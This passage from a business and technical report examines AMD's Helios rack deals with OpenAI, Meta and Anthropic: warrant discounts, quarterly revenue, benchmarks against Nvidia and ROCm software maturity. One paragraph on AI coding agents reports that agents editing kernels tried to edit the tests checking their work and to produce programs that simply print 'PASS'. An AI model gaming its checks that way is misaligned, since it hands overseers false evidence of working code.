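| Oracle | Autumn 2025 | – | 2026 | No warrant as of March 2026 |
| Meta | February 2026 | Up to 6 | Second half of 2026 | Warrant for up to 160 million shares, later a $1 billion investment |
| Microsoft | July 2026 | – | – | – |
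| Anthropic | July 2026 | Up to 2 | First half of 2027 | Investment of up to $5 billion |

Lisa Su told analysts on 3 November 2026 that all five had their first Helios racks running, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). Anthropic therefore had some racks months before the start date in its agreement. They were probably early machines for testing and first use, since a full gigawatt would take about 4,000 racks.

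AMD has also won a public customer. EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, chose AMD's MI430X chip for LUMI-AI, a machine due in the second half of 2027. That chip is built for scientific simulation, so the order is weak evidence of whether AI companies would choose Helios.

### How a warrant lowers the price

If OpenAI and Meta meet the conditions of their warrants, they can buy AMD shares for one cent each, so the shares would be almost free.

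1. *Grant.* On 5 October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at $0.01 each.
2. *Purchases.* The right vests, or becomes OpenAI's, in portions. The first portion vests after AMD delivers the first gigawatt, and the last only if purchases reach 6 gigawatts.
3. *Share price.* AMD's shares must also reach certain targets, which rise to $600 for the last portion.
4. *Other conditions.* OpenAI has to meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can use a portion that has vested.
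5. *Exercise.* OpenAI pays one cent per share and can then sell the shares. Any rights it has not earned by 5 October 2030 lapse.

OpenAI can give up a few of the shares instead of paying cash to exercise the warrant. Under the warrant's formula, if OpenAI exercises its right to Y shares when the market price is A and the exercise price is B, it receives Y × (A − B) ÷ A shares. At a market price of $165, it would give up about 1,600 shares out of 26.7 million.

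AMD blacked out the schedule of portions, so any estimate of the discount depends on assumptions. This one assumes that each gigawatt earns a sixth of the shares, or 26.7 million, that OpenAI meets every condition, and that a gigawatt of hardware costs $16 billion. It uses a share price of $165, roughly where AMD stood just before the deal, based on RTÉ's figures at the time of 1.62 billion shares and a market value of $267.23 billion.

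OpenAI first pays AMD the full $16 billion. It then buys 26.7 million AMD shares for about $267,000 and sells them for $4.4 billion. This brings the net cost of the gigawatt to $11.6 billion, 28% less than the invoice.

The result depends heavily on the share price when OpenAI sells:

| AMD share price | Value of 26.7 million shares | Real price of one gigawatt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $165, before the deal | $4.4 billion | $11.6 billion | 28% |
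| $300 | $8.0 billion | $8.0 billion | 50% |
| $552, close on 22 July 2026 | $14.7 billion | $1.3 billion | 92% |
| $600, the last target | $16.0 billion | Nothing | 100% |

So if AMD's shares stay near their July price, OpenAI could get its first gigawatt almost free. If the hardware price were higher, at $20 billion per gigawatt, the price reduction would be 74% at the same share price.

The discount AMD knowingly agreed to was much smaller than 92%. A conditional right to a share cannot be worth more than the share itself, so at the pre-announcement price of $165 the whole warrant was worth at most $26.4 billion, or 28% of the $96 billion that 6 gigawatts would cost on these assumptions. The rest of OpenAI's gain came from the rise in AMD's shares, which also benefited AMD's other shareholders. Their holdings gained about $63 billion on the day of the announcement alone, roughly twice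 what the warrant could have been worth even at the new, higher price.

The discount dilutes AMD's existing shareholders. AMD had about 1.63 billion shares in March 2026. If OpenAI and Meta earned their full 160 million shares each, existing shareholders would own about 84% of the company. They would still be better off if the two contracts raised AMD's value by more than a fifth.

The share price targets partly protect AMD's shareholders. If AMD's shares had stayed at $165, OpenAI would have missed the later targets and received fewer shares. But the targets also make the discount largest when AMD is thriving and could sell its chips without one.

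The text of the warrant calls it "a material inducement for OpenAI to enter into the Supply Agreement", and the two companies agreed to treat it for tax purposes as "a sales discount or allowance". OpenAI's order is therefore poor evidence that a large buyer would choose AMD's chips at the listed price. It does suggest that the chips were good enough for OpenAI to want at some price, since running even free chips requires a building, electricity and engineers.

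The warrants have also begun to affect AMD's accounts. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, AMD (2026) wrote that no shares had vested and that the warrants had not yet affected its accounts. By the third quarter, AMD was recording a $1.097 billion change in the value of its warrant liabilities, according to *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (Blackwood, 2026). AMD excludes this change from its adjusted profit of $3.47 billion, the figure most news reports used. Its net profit under standard accounting rules was $2.43 billion.

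### What is different about Anthropic's deal

OpenAI and Meta can become part-owners of AMD. ABI Research contrasted this with Nvidia's deals, in which Nvidia takes a stake in its customer, and thought AMD's approach would give OpenAI and Meta more influence over AMD's future products. With Anthropic, AMD used Nvidia's approach of investing in the customer.

Warrants and direct investments help the customer at different times. A warrant works like a rebate, so OpenAI has to find $16 billion for its first gigawatt before it gets any shares. It can't easily borrow against the warrant in the meantime, because AMD restricted its transfer. AMD's investment in Anthropic provides money earlier. Anthropic had received half of the $5 billion by late November, before most of the racks arrived.

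The Anthropic and OpenAI deals also cost AMD different amounts. For each gigawatt, AMD promised to invest up to $2.5 billion in Anthropic, and it receives shares of about that value in return. It promised OpenAI AMD shares worth $4.4 billion per gigawatt at the old price, and receives only the order. If AMD overpaid for its Anthropic shares by 20%, it would in effect be giving Anthropic about $0.4 billion per gigawatt, less than a tenth of what it promised OpenAI.

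If AMD's share price doubles, OpenAI's discount doubles too, but Anthropic gains nothing. AMD has kept that gain for its own shareholders but taken on the risk of holding Anthropic's shares.

### Are chipmakers creating their own demand?

Critics say chipmakers pay for their own sales, a charge that applies to more than warrants and investments. AMD also guarantees some partners' data-centre leases and, according to its quarterly report, may receive warrants from a partner in exchange. It has also signed multiyear agreements to rent capacity from cloud companies. If one of these companies buys AMD's chips to provide that capacity, AMD is paying for part of its own sale.

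The warrants could also create demand by helping OpenAI fund its purchases. Suppose OpenAI buys its first gigawatt for $16 billion, sells the shares it earns for $14.7 billion at the July price, and spends that on a second gigawatt. AMD would report $32 billion of sales, but only $17.3 billion would have come from OpenAI. The other $14.7 billion would have come from investors who bought AMD's shares, many of them because its sales were rising.

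Warrants amplify slumps as well as booms, because this cycle would also work in reverse. If AMD's shares fell to $250, each portion would be worth less than half as much, and OpenAI would probably miss the later price targets and earn no more shares. It would then pay nearly full price for the next gigawatt, most likely when AI companies were already struggling to raise money.

AMD's deals could be influencing which chips customers buy or how many they buy in total. AMD says in the warrant that it gave OpenAI the shares to win the order, which settles the first point. Such an inducement may only move an order from Nvidia to AMD, which is ordinary price competition. The more serious charge is that customers would buy far fewer chips from anyone if suppliers stopped helping them.

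The cash AMD has pledged to Anthropic and Meta is too small to have had that effect. It totals $6 billion, which would pay for less than half a gigawatt. The concern is more plausible for the industry as a whole. Nvidia's investments are larger than AMD's, and the German report *Chipkonzerne als Investoren* (2026) described how financing new AI capacity was tying chipmakers and their customers closer together.

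On the November call, Su said that more than 10 million people had activated Meta's Muse agent in its first six weeks, according to the transcript in *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial site Eastmoney. AMD and its customers can cite this number in reply as evidence that people are using the products, but it doesn't show much, because people will try a free product that they would never pay for.

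Anthropic's accounts are more convincing, because its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion covered about 97% of its operating costs, including research. Some of that revenue came from start-ups that were spending investors' money, and a little came from AMD, which uses Claude. Still, customers pay for nearly all of Anthropic's costs, so it does not owe its present size to financial support from its suppliers.

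AMD's server processor sales also support this reply. They more than doubled in the same quarter, even though customers earn warrant shares only by buying Instinct GPUs. AMD attributes much of this growth to AI agents, so the demand still depends partly on the AI boom.

The reply is much more convincing for the chips customers use now than for the many gigawatts they plan to install by 2030. Anthropic's 2026 revenue isn't proof that its customers will pay for several times as much computing in 2029.

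The clearest evidence of demand for the computing would be a large repeat order from a customer that had no warrant or investment from AMD. Oracle could place such an order, although its own tenants may have received support from a supplier. Demand would also be evident if Helios racks stayed busy and rental prices held up while supply grew quickly. AI companies have ordered too much if they start subletting capacity for less than they pay.

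AMD's accounts could give an early warning of trouble. At the end of the third quarter it held $11.5 billion of inventory, almost two quarters' worth at the rate it was then selling. AMD said it was preparing for new data-centre products, and a company about to increase its sales sharply would need that much inventory. The same amount would look much worse in late 2027 if sales had stopped growing or customers had become slow to pay.

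### AMD's third quarter of 2026

AMD's third-quarter revenue was $13.4 billion, up 45% from a year earlier. Its data-centre division brought in $8.5 billion, or 64% of the total, up 97%. Revenue slightly exceeded analysts' expectations, and AMD's shares rose more than 5% in late trading (Wheatley, 2026, *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*).

The $8.5 billion includes server processors, so it overstates AMD's success against Nvidia. AMD gave no separate figure for accelerators, but Su expected revenue from data-centre AI, which is mainly accelerators and their racks, to overtake revenue from server processors in the fourth quarter. Data-centre AI revenue must therefore have been less than half of the division's total in the third quarter, or under about $4.3 billion.

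AMD's accelerator business also grew more slowly than its server processor business. If server processor sales more than doubled and the whole division grew 97%, the rest must have grown by less than 97%. Much of AMD's record quarter thus came from the business in which it competes with Intel. Some of those processors go into machines built around rival accelerators. OpenAI chose AMD's processors for its first custom accelerator systems, so AMD can earn money from OpenAI's efforts to replace the GPUs it buys from other companies.

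The accelerator business should grow much faster once Helios ships in volume. AMD forecast fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, plus or minus 3%. Dina (2026) points out in *AMD earnings* that this would exceed Intel's revenue for the first time. If AMD's other divisions stay at their third-quarter level of $4.8 billion, the data-centre division would need to bring in about $12.2 billion. More than half of that, or at least $6.1 billion, would come from AI, which implies growth of over 40% in a single quarter.

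### The forecast for 2027

AMD expects its total revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027. Three months earlier, it had forecast that server processor revenue would rise by more than 70% that year, according to StatementDog's *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript with a Chinese summary. In November it raised that forecast, saying server processor revenue would double and AI revenue would grow even faster. Su said customers had expanded their plans and AMD had secured more supply. Demand still exceeded what AMD could make.

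Comparing these forecasts with the planned gigawatts requires an estimate of AMD's AI revenue. AMD's total revenue should be about $52 billion in 2026, so growth of 80% would take it to $94 billion in 2027. AMD expects more than 80% of that, or at least $75 billion, to come from data centres. Data centres should bring in roughly $33 billion in 2026. If half of that comes from server processors, and sales of those processors then double, they will contribute $33 billion in 2027, leaving about $42 billion from AI.

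Kovar reported that customers planned to install roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD's systems in 2027. At that capacity, the $42 billion comes to about $14 billion per gigawatt, a little below the $16 billion assumed above. AMD's forecast therefore fits its customers' announced plans fairly well, but it depends on nearly all of that capacity arriving on time.

### How much depends on a few customers?

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each planned a first gigawatt, and those three gigawatts would fill AMD's whole plan for 2027. The actual mix will be different, because OpenAI and Meta started in 2026 and other companies are buying too. But if even one of the three postponed a gigawatt, AMD could lose about $16 billion of revenue, or 17% of the $94 billion.

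Analysts raised the issue in November 2025, when OpenAI was AMD's only customer on this scale. According to StatementDog's *超微半導體 (AMD) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), management answered that it was working closely with several large customers and had planned its supply so that they could all install chips at the same time. AMD's later agreements with Meta and Anthropic support that answer.

In November 2026 an analyst asked Su whether customers would have the financing and land for the 3 gigawatts. She replied that AMD had planned the installations jointly with its customers, had "good visibility" into land, power and data-centre infrastructure for 2027, and knew which data centres the GPUs would go to. In the answer that Kovar quoted, she did not mention financing.

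Su said little about Anthropic on the same call. She listed it among the companies with Helios racks and said one of its engineers had used Claude to get the company's latest model running on AMD's older MI355X in a weekend.

Having several large customers protects AMD if one of them runs into trouble or changes its mind, but much less in a general slump, because OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on rising demand for AI and on investors who expect it to continue. Meta is less exposed to a slump because it can pay for chips with advertising revenue, but it too could cut back if its AI products disappointed.

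## Can AMD's systems do the work of Nvidia's?

AMD's systems can probably do much of Nvidia's inference work, at least for customers with their own engineers. On paper Helios matches Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, and in 2026 AMD's older MI355X came close to Nvidia's previous generation in several inference tests. There is much less evidence about training. AMD's own laboratory produced the main performance measurement of the MI455X, the chip Anthropic ordered.

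### The two racks on paper

Helios and the Vera Rubin NVL72 each link 72 GPUs so closely that they can work on one model together. The specifications below come mostly from Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* and StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.

| Per rack | Helios (MI455X) | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Basis |
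|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 72 | Makers' figures |
| Memory | 31.1 TB | 20.7 TB | Makers' figures |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,680 TB/s | 1,580 TB/s | Makers' figures per GPU, times 72 |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 2.9 exaflops | 2.5 exaflops | Makers' figures per GPU, times 72 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1.4 exaflops | 1.3 exaflops | Makers' figures per GPU, times 72 |
| Links within the rack | 260 TB/s | 260 TB/s | AMD's figure; Nvidia's per GPU, times 72 |
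| Links between racks | 43 TB/s | About 29 TB/s | AMD's figure and its claim of a 50% lead |
| Power | – | About 227 kW | Estimate from Nvidia's test of 32 GPUs |

A system's memory limits how large a model it can hold and how many users can share that model. A model with a trillion parameters of four bits each fills 500 gigabytes. Two MI455Xs hold 864 gigabytes and two Rubin GPUs hold 576, which leaves 364 free on AMD's pair and 76 on Nvidia's. The free memory stores intermediate results for every open conversation, so AMD's pair could serve almost five times as many conversations at once. If an operator spreads the model over a whole rack, the parameters take up little of the total and AMD's advantage shrinks to about 50%. Training commonly needs around 16 bytes per parameter, because the software also keeps a record of recent adjustments. The same model would then take 16 terabytes, leaving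 15 free on AMD's Helios rack and less than 5 on Nvidia's.

Memory bandwidth determines how fast a GPU can fetch a model's parameters, and so how quickly a single user gets an answer. AMD's MI455X has only 6% more bandwidth than Nvidia's Rubin, even though it has twelve stacks of memory to Rubin's eight. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) write in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, a SemiAnalysis article, that Nvidia had its suppliers rework their memory to run about 40% faster than AMD's so that Rubin could catch up with the MI455X. If so, competition from AMD improved Nvidia's product before AMD had shipped any Helios racks.

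Arithmetic speed matters most in training and when a model reads a long prompt, because the GPU can then work on many tokens at once. Inference often uses 4-bit numbers, while much of training needs more precise ones. AMD claims a 15% lead per GPU in 4-bit arithmetic. But TechRadar's *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute* pointed out that Nvidia's published figure for its whole rack is higher than AMD's, so which company leads depends on which of Nvidia's figures is used. All of these figures are theoretical peaks. According to Tom's Hardware, AMD acknowledged in a conference session that real performance is likely to be much lower.

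The two systems are equal in the links inside a rack, which matter whenever several GPUs share a model. Training on thousands of GPUs also depends on the links between racks, where AMD needs three network cards per GPU to reach 43 terabytes a second. Shan and colleagues expect most buyers to install two, which would cut the speed to 29 and erase AMD's lead. Helios also relies on Broadcom for the switches inside the rack, while Nvidia designs its own to fit its GPUs.

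AMD gave no power figure for Helios in its launch announcement. Nvidia (2026) reported an operating power of 100.89 kilowatts for 32 Rubin GPUs, which would come to about 227 kilowatts for 72. If a Helios rack needs as much, the 1.6 gigawatts assumed above for Anthropic's racks would power about 7,000 racks instead of 8,000.

Burke (2026) called this the first generation in which AMD starts level with Nvidia's best rack on specifications, in *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72*. The table supports that, but some buyers will get less powerful chips. Most of Meta's order is for a version with half the computing silicon and half as many memory stacks, according to Shan and colleagues. Meta's recommendation teams chose it, and the lab that develops Meta's large language models has no interest in it. Meta's contract for up to 6 gigawatts is therefore weaker evidence that AMD can take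 over language-model work than its size suggests. In November AMD also introduced the MI450X, which is as fast as the MI455X but has 288 gigabytes of memory, the same as Rubin. Peddie (2026) noted in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* that AMD gave no price or delivery date for it.

### Test results in 2026

The industry body MLCommons runs MLPerf, a set of tests in which chipmakers submit results and review each other's. AMD's 2026 entries up to September used the MI355X and other older chips, according to its *Posts tagged MLPerf*. The MI355X competes with Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300.

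| 2026 | Test and model | AMD | Nvidia | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | MLPerf Inference v6.0, Llama 2 70B, 4-bit | One MI355X server | One B300 server | AMD at 92% to 104% of Nvidia's speed |
| September | MLPerf Inference v6.1, DeepSeek-R1 | 512 MI355X | 288 GB300 or GB200 | AMD's cluster fastest |
| September | MLPerf Inference v6.1, GPT-OSS 120B | 8 or 72 MI355X | 8 or 72 GB300 | Nvidia faster at both sizes |
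| October | AMD's laboratory, DeepSeek-R1 | MI455X | Vera Rubin's September result | AMD up to 30% faster per GPU |
| November | MLPerf Training v6.1, DeepSeek-V3 671B | – | 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs | 4.14 minutes |

According to StorageReview, the MI355X ran Llama 2 in April at 92% of the B300's speed when it had all its requests at once, 93% when they arrived at irregular intervals, and 104% under stricter limits on response time. These results are good, but the test was easy because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and fits on one GPU at four bits per parameter, so the server's performance depended little on the links between chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) also warned that the chipmakers' results were only partly comparable, because each company chose the configurations and models that suited it.

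AMD's first place in September owed a lot to the size of its cluster. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reported that 512 MI355Xs had the highest speed on DeepSeek-R1, but Nvidia's largest entries used 288 GPUs. With 78% more chips, AMD could win even if each one did considerably less work than Nvidia's. Nvidia won the GPT-OSS test, which is a fairer comparison because both companies used the same number of chips. In the same round, Vera Rubin was 95% faster than the GB300. A system that only matches the GB300 therefore does about half the work of the Vera Rubin rack that Anthropic could order from Nvidia in 2027.

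AMD's October test is the most relevant to Anthropic's order. The MI455X produced 21,333 tokens a second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1, which implies about 16,400 for Vera Rubin if AMD's lead was the full 30%. Peddie cautioned that AMD ran the test itself, did not submit it to MLPerf, and measured total output without the response-time limits that matter to users. The dates also favoured AMD, which compared its October software with a result Nvidia had submitted for September. Between the April and September rounds, Nvidia had made its systems up to 1.6 times as fast through better software alone. A further gain of 30% would erase AMD's lead.

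AMD's claim that Helios gives up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's rack has even weaker support. AMD (2026) said in a footnote that it had estimated both the speeds and the hourly prices.

AMD has far less evidence of how well its systems train models. In June it entered three MLPerf training tests with older chips, and the only language model it trained from scratch had 8 billion parameters. Nvidia was the only company with results on all seven tests in November's round, according to *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog. On DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs took 4.14 minutes and the same number of GB300s took 8.03, according to Nvidia (2026). These runs are much shorter than the weeks a developer spends training a new model. But Nvidia also lost less than 3% of its efficiency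 when it went from 256 GPUs to 1,024, and a buyer would want similar evidence about Helios before training on it.

Nvidia also published a result for AI agents, which send a model long and growing histories of their work. Running the Kimi K3 model, Vera Rubin produced more than ten times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GB300. The result was provisional, pending MLCommons' checks. The GB300 also did especially poorly in this comparison because 48 of those GPUs were handling just 48 requests at once in order to answer fast enough. Still, coding agents need fast answers on long histories, and AMD will have to show that Helios can provide them too.

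### What a token costs

A slower chip can still be the better buy if it is cheap enough. SemiAnalysis repeatedly tests popular models on Nvidia's and AMD's chips with free serving software, and divides each chip's hourly cost by the number of tokens it processes per hour. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes the February version of the benchmark. The August figures below are in dollars per million tokens, counting both prompts and answers, for prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. They can be compared only between chips running the same model.

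| Model | Chip | Slow replies | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, 671B | Nvidia H100 | $0.439 | $1.158 | $2.106 |
| DeepSeek R1, 671B | AMD MI355X | $0.190 | $0.264 | $0.376 |
| GLM 5/5.1, 744B, 4-bit | AMD MI325X | $0.622 | $0.989 | $1.531 |
| GLM 5/5.1, 744B, 4-bit | AMD MI355X | $0.204 | $0.225 | $0.241 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.6T, 4-bit | AMD MI355X | $0.020 | $0.056 | $0.108 |

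The first two rows, from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, make AMD look better than it should because they compare its chips with Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* has a more useful comparison for AMD's own customers. Fast replies from that model cost 84% less on the MI355X than on the MI325X.

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* estimates that a big cloud company pays $1.50 an hour to own and run an MI355X, compared with $2.26 for a B300 and $2.31 for a GB300, both newer Nvidia chips. By this rough comparison, the MI355X matches a GB300 on cost if it does 65% as much work. At the speeds measured in April on Llama 2, its tokens would cost 28% to 36% less than the B300's. The lower cost explains why AMD can sell a chip that loses many speed tests, though the token estimate covers one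 old model and leaves out the extra engineers a buyer may need.

Nvidia and AMD draw opposite conclusions from the same benchmark. In March Nvidia used it to claim that the GB300 produced tokens at one thirty-fifth of the cost of its older Hopper chips, with its competitors in between. AMD replied in *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) that the MI355X often matched or beat the GB300 when both ran in the same mode. Both claims can be true, because Nvidia chose a mode with 4-bit numbers and software that predicts several tokens at a time, and its advantage was greatest when a model ran across many GPUs. According to a SemiWiki summary of SemiAnalysis's February findings, AMD was at least six months behind in open software for that kind of work.

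### From CUDA to ROCm

PyTorch hides much of the difference between the two companies' chips by calling a CUDA kernel on an Nvidia GPU and a ROCm kernel on an AMD GPU. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang do the same for whole models. They also group users' requests and manage memory. A company that runs a popular open model through one of these programs may need to change little besides its installation.

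Kernels that developers wrote themselves for CUDA still need reworking, because many depend on details of the chip, such as how many threads run in step. That number is 32 on Nvidia's GPUs and 64 on AMD's MI355X, but AMD has changed it to 32 on the MI455X. The new chip can also read NVFP4, Nvidia's format for 4-bit numbers, so a model stored that way needs no conversion. These changes should make it easier to move from Nvidia to AMD.

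Moving to the MI455X means extra work for AMD and its existing customers. Shan and colleagues write that the chip's instruction set is completely different from the MI355X's, while Rubin's is very similar to Blackwell's. Anthropic will therefore need new versions of much of the low-level code it tuned for its MI355Xs, and its earlier experience with AMD will help less with Helios than it first appears. It can still use its engineers' knowledge of ROCm and any code they wrote at a higher level.

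In July, AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) announced that PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang were already "enabled" on the MI455X, a term that can describe software of widely varying quality. At the time, PyTorch's new code for the chip had no automatic tests on the hardware and left out several of the fastest methods, according to Shan and colleagues. SGLang's nightly process built and published a package for the chip without testing it. AMD had planned to have nightly tests of vLLM and SGLang on the MI455X by the July conference, but had postponed them until October.

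The largest gap was in running one model across many machines. Operators do this in two main ways:

1. *Separating reading from writing.* One group of GPUs reads prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and another writes the answers, which takes a lot of memory bandwidth. The first group has to send its intermediate results to the second.
2. *Spreading out the experts.* Many large models consist of "experts", parts that each handle only some tokens. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 in each such layer. On 8 GPUs, each GPU has to hold 32 of them, while on 64 GPUs each holds 4 and has more memory free for conversations. Nvidia reported that this raised output per GPU by up to 2.28 times on a similar model.

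Each method worked alone on the MI355X, but combinations often failed. One setup for DeepSeek-R1 scored about 94% on school mathematics problems, except at 64 simultaneous requests, where it scored about 80%. An earlier version of the same fault had produced fluent answers that were all wrong. AMD fixed that version in June but did not prioritize the remaining drop in accuracy. Such faults are worse than slow code because an operator may not notice them until users complain.

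In July, no open serving program could yet spread a model's experts across a Helios rack. The fast links between the 72 GPUs are the main reason to buy a rack instead of separate servers, so customers who depended on such programs could not have got the full benefit of Helios at launch.

### Who can manage without CUDA?

Anthropic is much less exposed to these gaps than an ordinary buyer. It runs Claude on its own serving software, so a missing test in vLLM need not delay Anthropic. It also knows the structure of its next model months before the model goes on sale, so its engineers can tune kernels for it early.

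A company that serves other developers' open models has to wait for someone else to do this work. AMD (2026) reported that its engineers made DeepSeek V4 more than 100 times faster on the MI355X within a month, without changing the hardware. Customers who tried the model at the start therefore got less than 1% of the performance available a few weeks later.

Microsoft used AMD's MI300X but skipped the next two generations because of unreliable memory and poor software, according to Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis. Microsoft has now returned to AMD for Helios. SemiAnalysis once gave AMD no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia, but by July it gave AMD "a great chance of success" if AMD could speed up rack production and give its programmers enough GPUs. This change of mind deserves some weight because SemiAnalysis uses ROCm every day and reports more bugs to AMD than any other customer.

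### Can Claude close the gap?

AI coding agents have produced useful improvements on AMD's chips, though mostly on single machines. The work suits them because a computer can check most of the result. An agent finds the kernel that takes the most time, rewrites it, tests whether it still gives the right numbers, times it and tries again. If a kernel takes 40% of the running time and the agent doubles its speed, the total time falls by 20% and output rises by 25%.

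AMD has built such an agent, called GEAK. One of its rewrites raised the MI355X's total output by about 21.8% on one task. On the kernels that run a model's experts, which matter most for the largest models, GEAK's gains stalled at around 10%. AMD also released ROCm.ai, a set of tools that helps Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor write code for its GPUs. Anthropic's competitors can therefore use agents to write code for AMD's chips too.

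Su's November example of a weekend's work with Claude resembles one that Tom Brown gave at AMD's July conference, where he described using Claude to get Anthropic's own serving software working on AMD's hardware. This is strong evidence that the first step of moving to AMD now takes Anthropic much less work, since a team might once have spent months on it. But software that works can still be slow, and Brown didn't give its speed or cost. At SemiAnalysis, a team of two or three engineers similarly used Claude Code and Codex to fix faults that stopped new open models from running on AMD's chips on the day of release.

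Agents also cheat, so AMD had to stop them from editing the tests that checked their work, and one of its tools looks for programs that simply print "PASS". GEAK also at first timed the old kernel by mistake instead of the agent's new one. Shan and colleagues concluded that it had become easier to write a kernel than to trust its measured speed. For Anthropic, a false speed-up would waste money, and a wrong answer that the tests missed would damage Claude itself.

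A shortage of GPUs at AMD may limit what agents can do, because each agent needs GPUs to test its code. AMD planned to give its developers another 2,000 MI355Xs in July and 6,000 more GPUs later in the year, but even then its developers would have less than a tenth of the capacity Nvidia gives its own. The joint project with Anthropic could help, because the first gigawatt of Helios racks would contain about 288,000 GPUs, and if Anthropic set aside 1% of them, almost 3,000 would be available for testing.

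AMD publishes the source code of its compiler and most of its kernels, which lets an agent trace a fault through every layer. The evidence so far suggests that Claude will reduce the cost of moving to AMD's chips and make it much easier to maintain code for several kinds of chip. But it does not show that agents can make a whole rack run reliably.

### From promise to shipment

AMD announced Helios in mid-2025. That October, it named Oracle as the first customer, with an order for about 50,000 GPUs, or roughly 700 racks, and promised memory bandwidth of 19.6 terabytes a second per GPU (Tom's Hardware, 2025). The finished chip reached 23.3 terabytes a second. AMD dropped a planned feature that would have given each GPU up to a terabyte of slower extra memory, probably because memory was scarce.

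Forecasts of when AMD would deliver its systems differed by almost a year. AMD told customers to expect "volume deployments" in the second half of 2026. SemiAnalysis expected only small numbers in that period and large-scale production in 2027. The Next Web reported that AMD would ship engineering samples in late 2026 and start mass production in the second quarter of 2027.

Lisa Su contradicted the later dates at the July launch by saying that Helios was in full production, according to Constellation Research's *AMD makes case for integrated Helios AI stack with new GPUs, CPUs*. Two days later, Shan and colleagues reported that rack production was slow and blamed two design choices. Workers have to fit 1,728 cables between the switches and the back of each rack, and any of them can fail. The signals from AMD's GPUs are also too weak for much of the copper wiring, so each rack needs more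 than 550 extra chips to restore them, and technicians have to tune these chips one by one. Nvidia had problems with similar cables in an earlier rack and removed them from Vera Rubin, but too late for AMD to do the same.

On 3 November, Su told analysts that five customers had their first racks running and that AMD had started shipping the MI455X "in volume" in the third quarter. Kovar reported that the customers were running their latest models with "very strong performance", but Su gave no measurements. The next day, *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑* (박, 2026) cited a Reuters report that Meta was testing early systems. The two accounts are compatible, because a customer can test a rack by running a real model on it. Supermicro began shipping Helios early that month, and AMD expected Dell, HPE and Lenovo to follow before the end of the year.

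So AMD kept its promise to ship in 2026, but probably not in large numbers. On the earlier estimates, its data-centre AI revenue will rise from under $4.3 billion in the third quarter to at least $6.1 billion in the fourth. At the $4 million per rack assumed above, AMD will sell about 450 Helios racks in the fourth quarter if Helios accounts for only the increase, or about 1,500 (500 a month) if it accounts for all the revenue. The 3 gigawatts that customers plan to install in 2027 would take about 12,000 racks, or 1,000 a month.

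## How strong was Nvidia's position after the deal?

In the autumn of 2026 Nvidia's data-centre business was more than twelve times the size of AMD's and growing slightly faster. Nvidia had more orders than it could fill and was about to raise its prices. Those prices were also its main weakness, because customers could save a lot by switching once chips were no longer scarce.

### Nvidia's answer to its rivals

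On Nvidia's August earnings call, analysts pressed the company on how it would keep its lead. One asked Jensen Huang, then chief executive, about Nvidia's share of inference, according to FactSet's transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Another asked why Nvidia was investing in OpenAI and Anthropic while both were designing their own chips. OpenAI had been claiming that its chip, Jalapeño, was better than Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

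Huang gave no figure for inference. He argued that many rival chips only do inference for "one cloud or one service", while customers can use Nvidia's systems to prepare data, train models and run them in any cloud. If so, owners can keep Nvidia's systems busy for more of the day. Suppose an inference-only machine costs $100 a day and works 60% of the time because demand drops at night. A machine that can switch to training at night might work 90% of the time, so it could cost $150 a day and still match the first machine's cost per hour of useful work. This argument is strong against chips that only do inference, but weak against AMD's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which can also train models.

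Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, later gave some evidence that the company's machines keep their value. According to Eastmoney's transcript of her November call, she said customers were renewing leases on Hopper chips, which date from 2022, at up to twice the original price. Rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch. But rents for almost any accelerator would rise in a shortage, so these figures are weak evidence of how much customers value flexibility.

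Huang also pointed to customers who don't want to design their own chips and who, he said, need a whole system built for them. That need protects Nvidia from custom chips more than from AMD, which also sells complete racks. Nvidia groups these customers, including smaller clouds, national AI projects and ordinary companies, into one category, which brought in $40.3 billion in the quarter that ended in July, compared with $48.7 billion from the largest cloud companies. The category also includes some indirect sales to those large companies. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* lists large cloud companies renting from smaller ones among the sources of its growth, and the large companies could later move that work to their own chips.

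Nvidia is also moving into AMD's strongest business, server processors. Its Vera processor competes with the AMD processors that brought in about half of AMD's data-centre revenue in 2026. Nvidia saw demand for about $20 billion of server processors and expected its revenue from them to more than double in its next fiscal year. AMD expects its own server processor sales to double in 2027, so both companies seem able to grow in this market for now.

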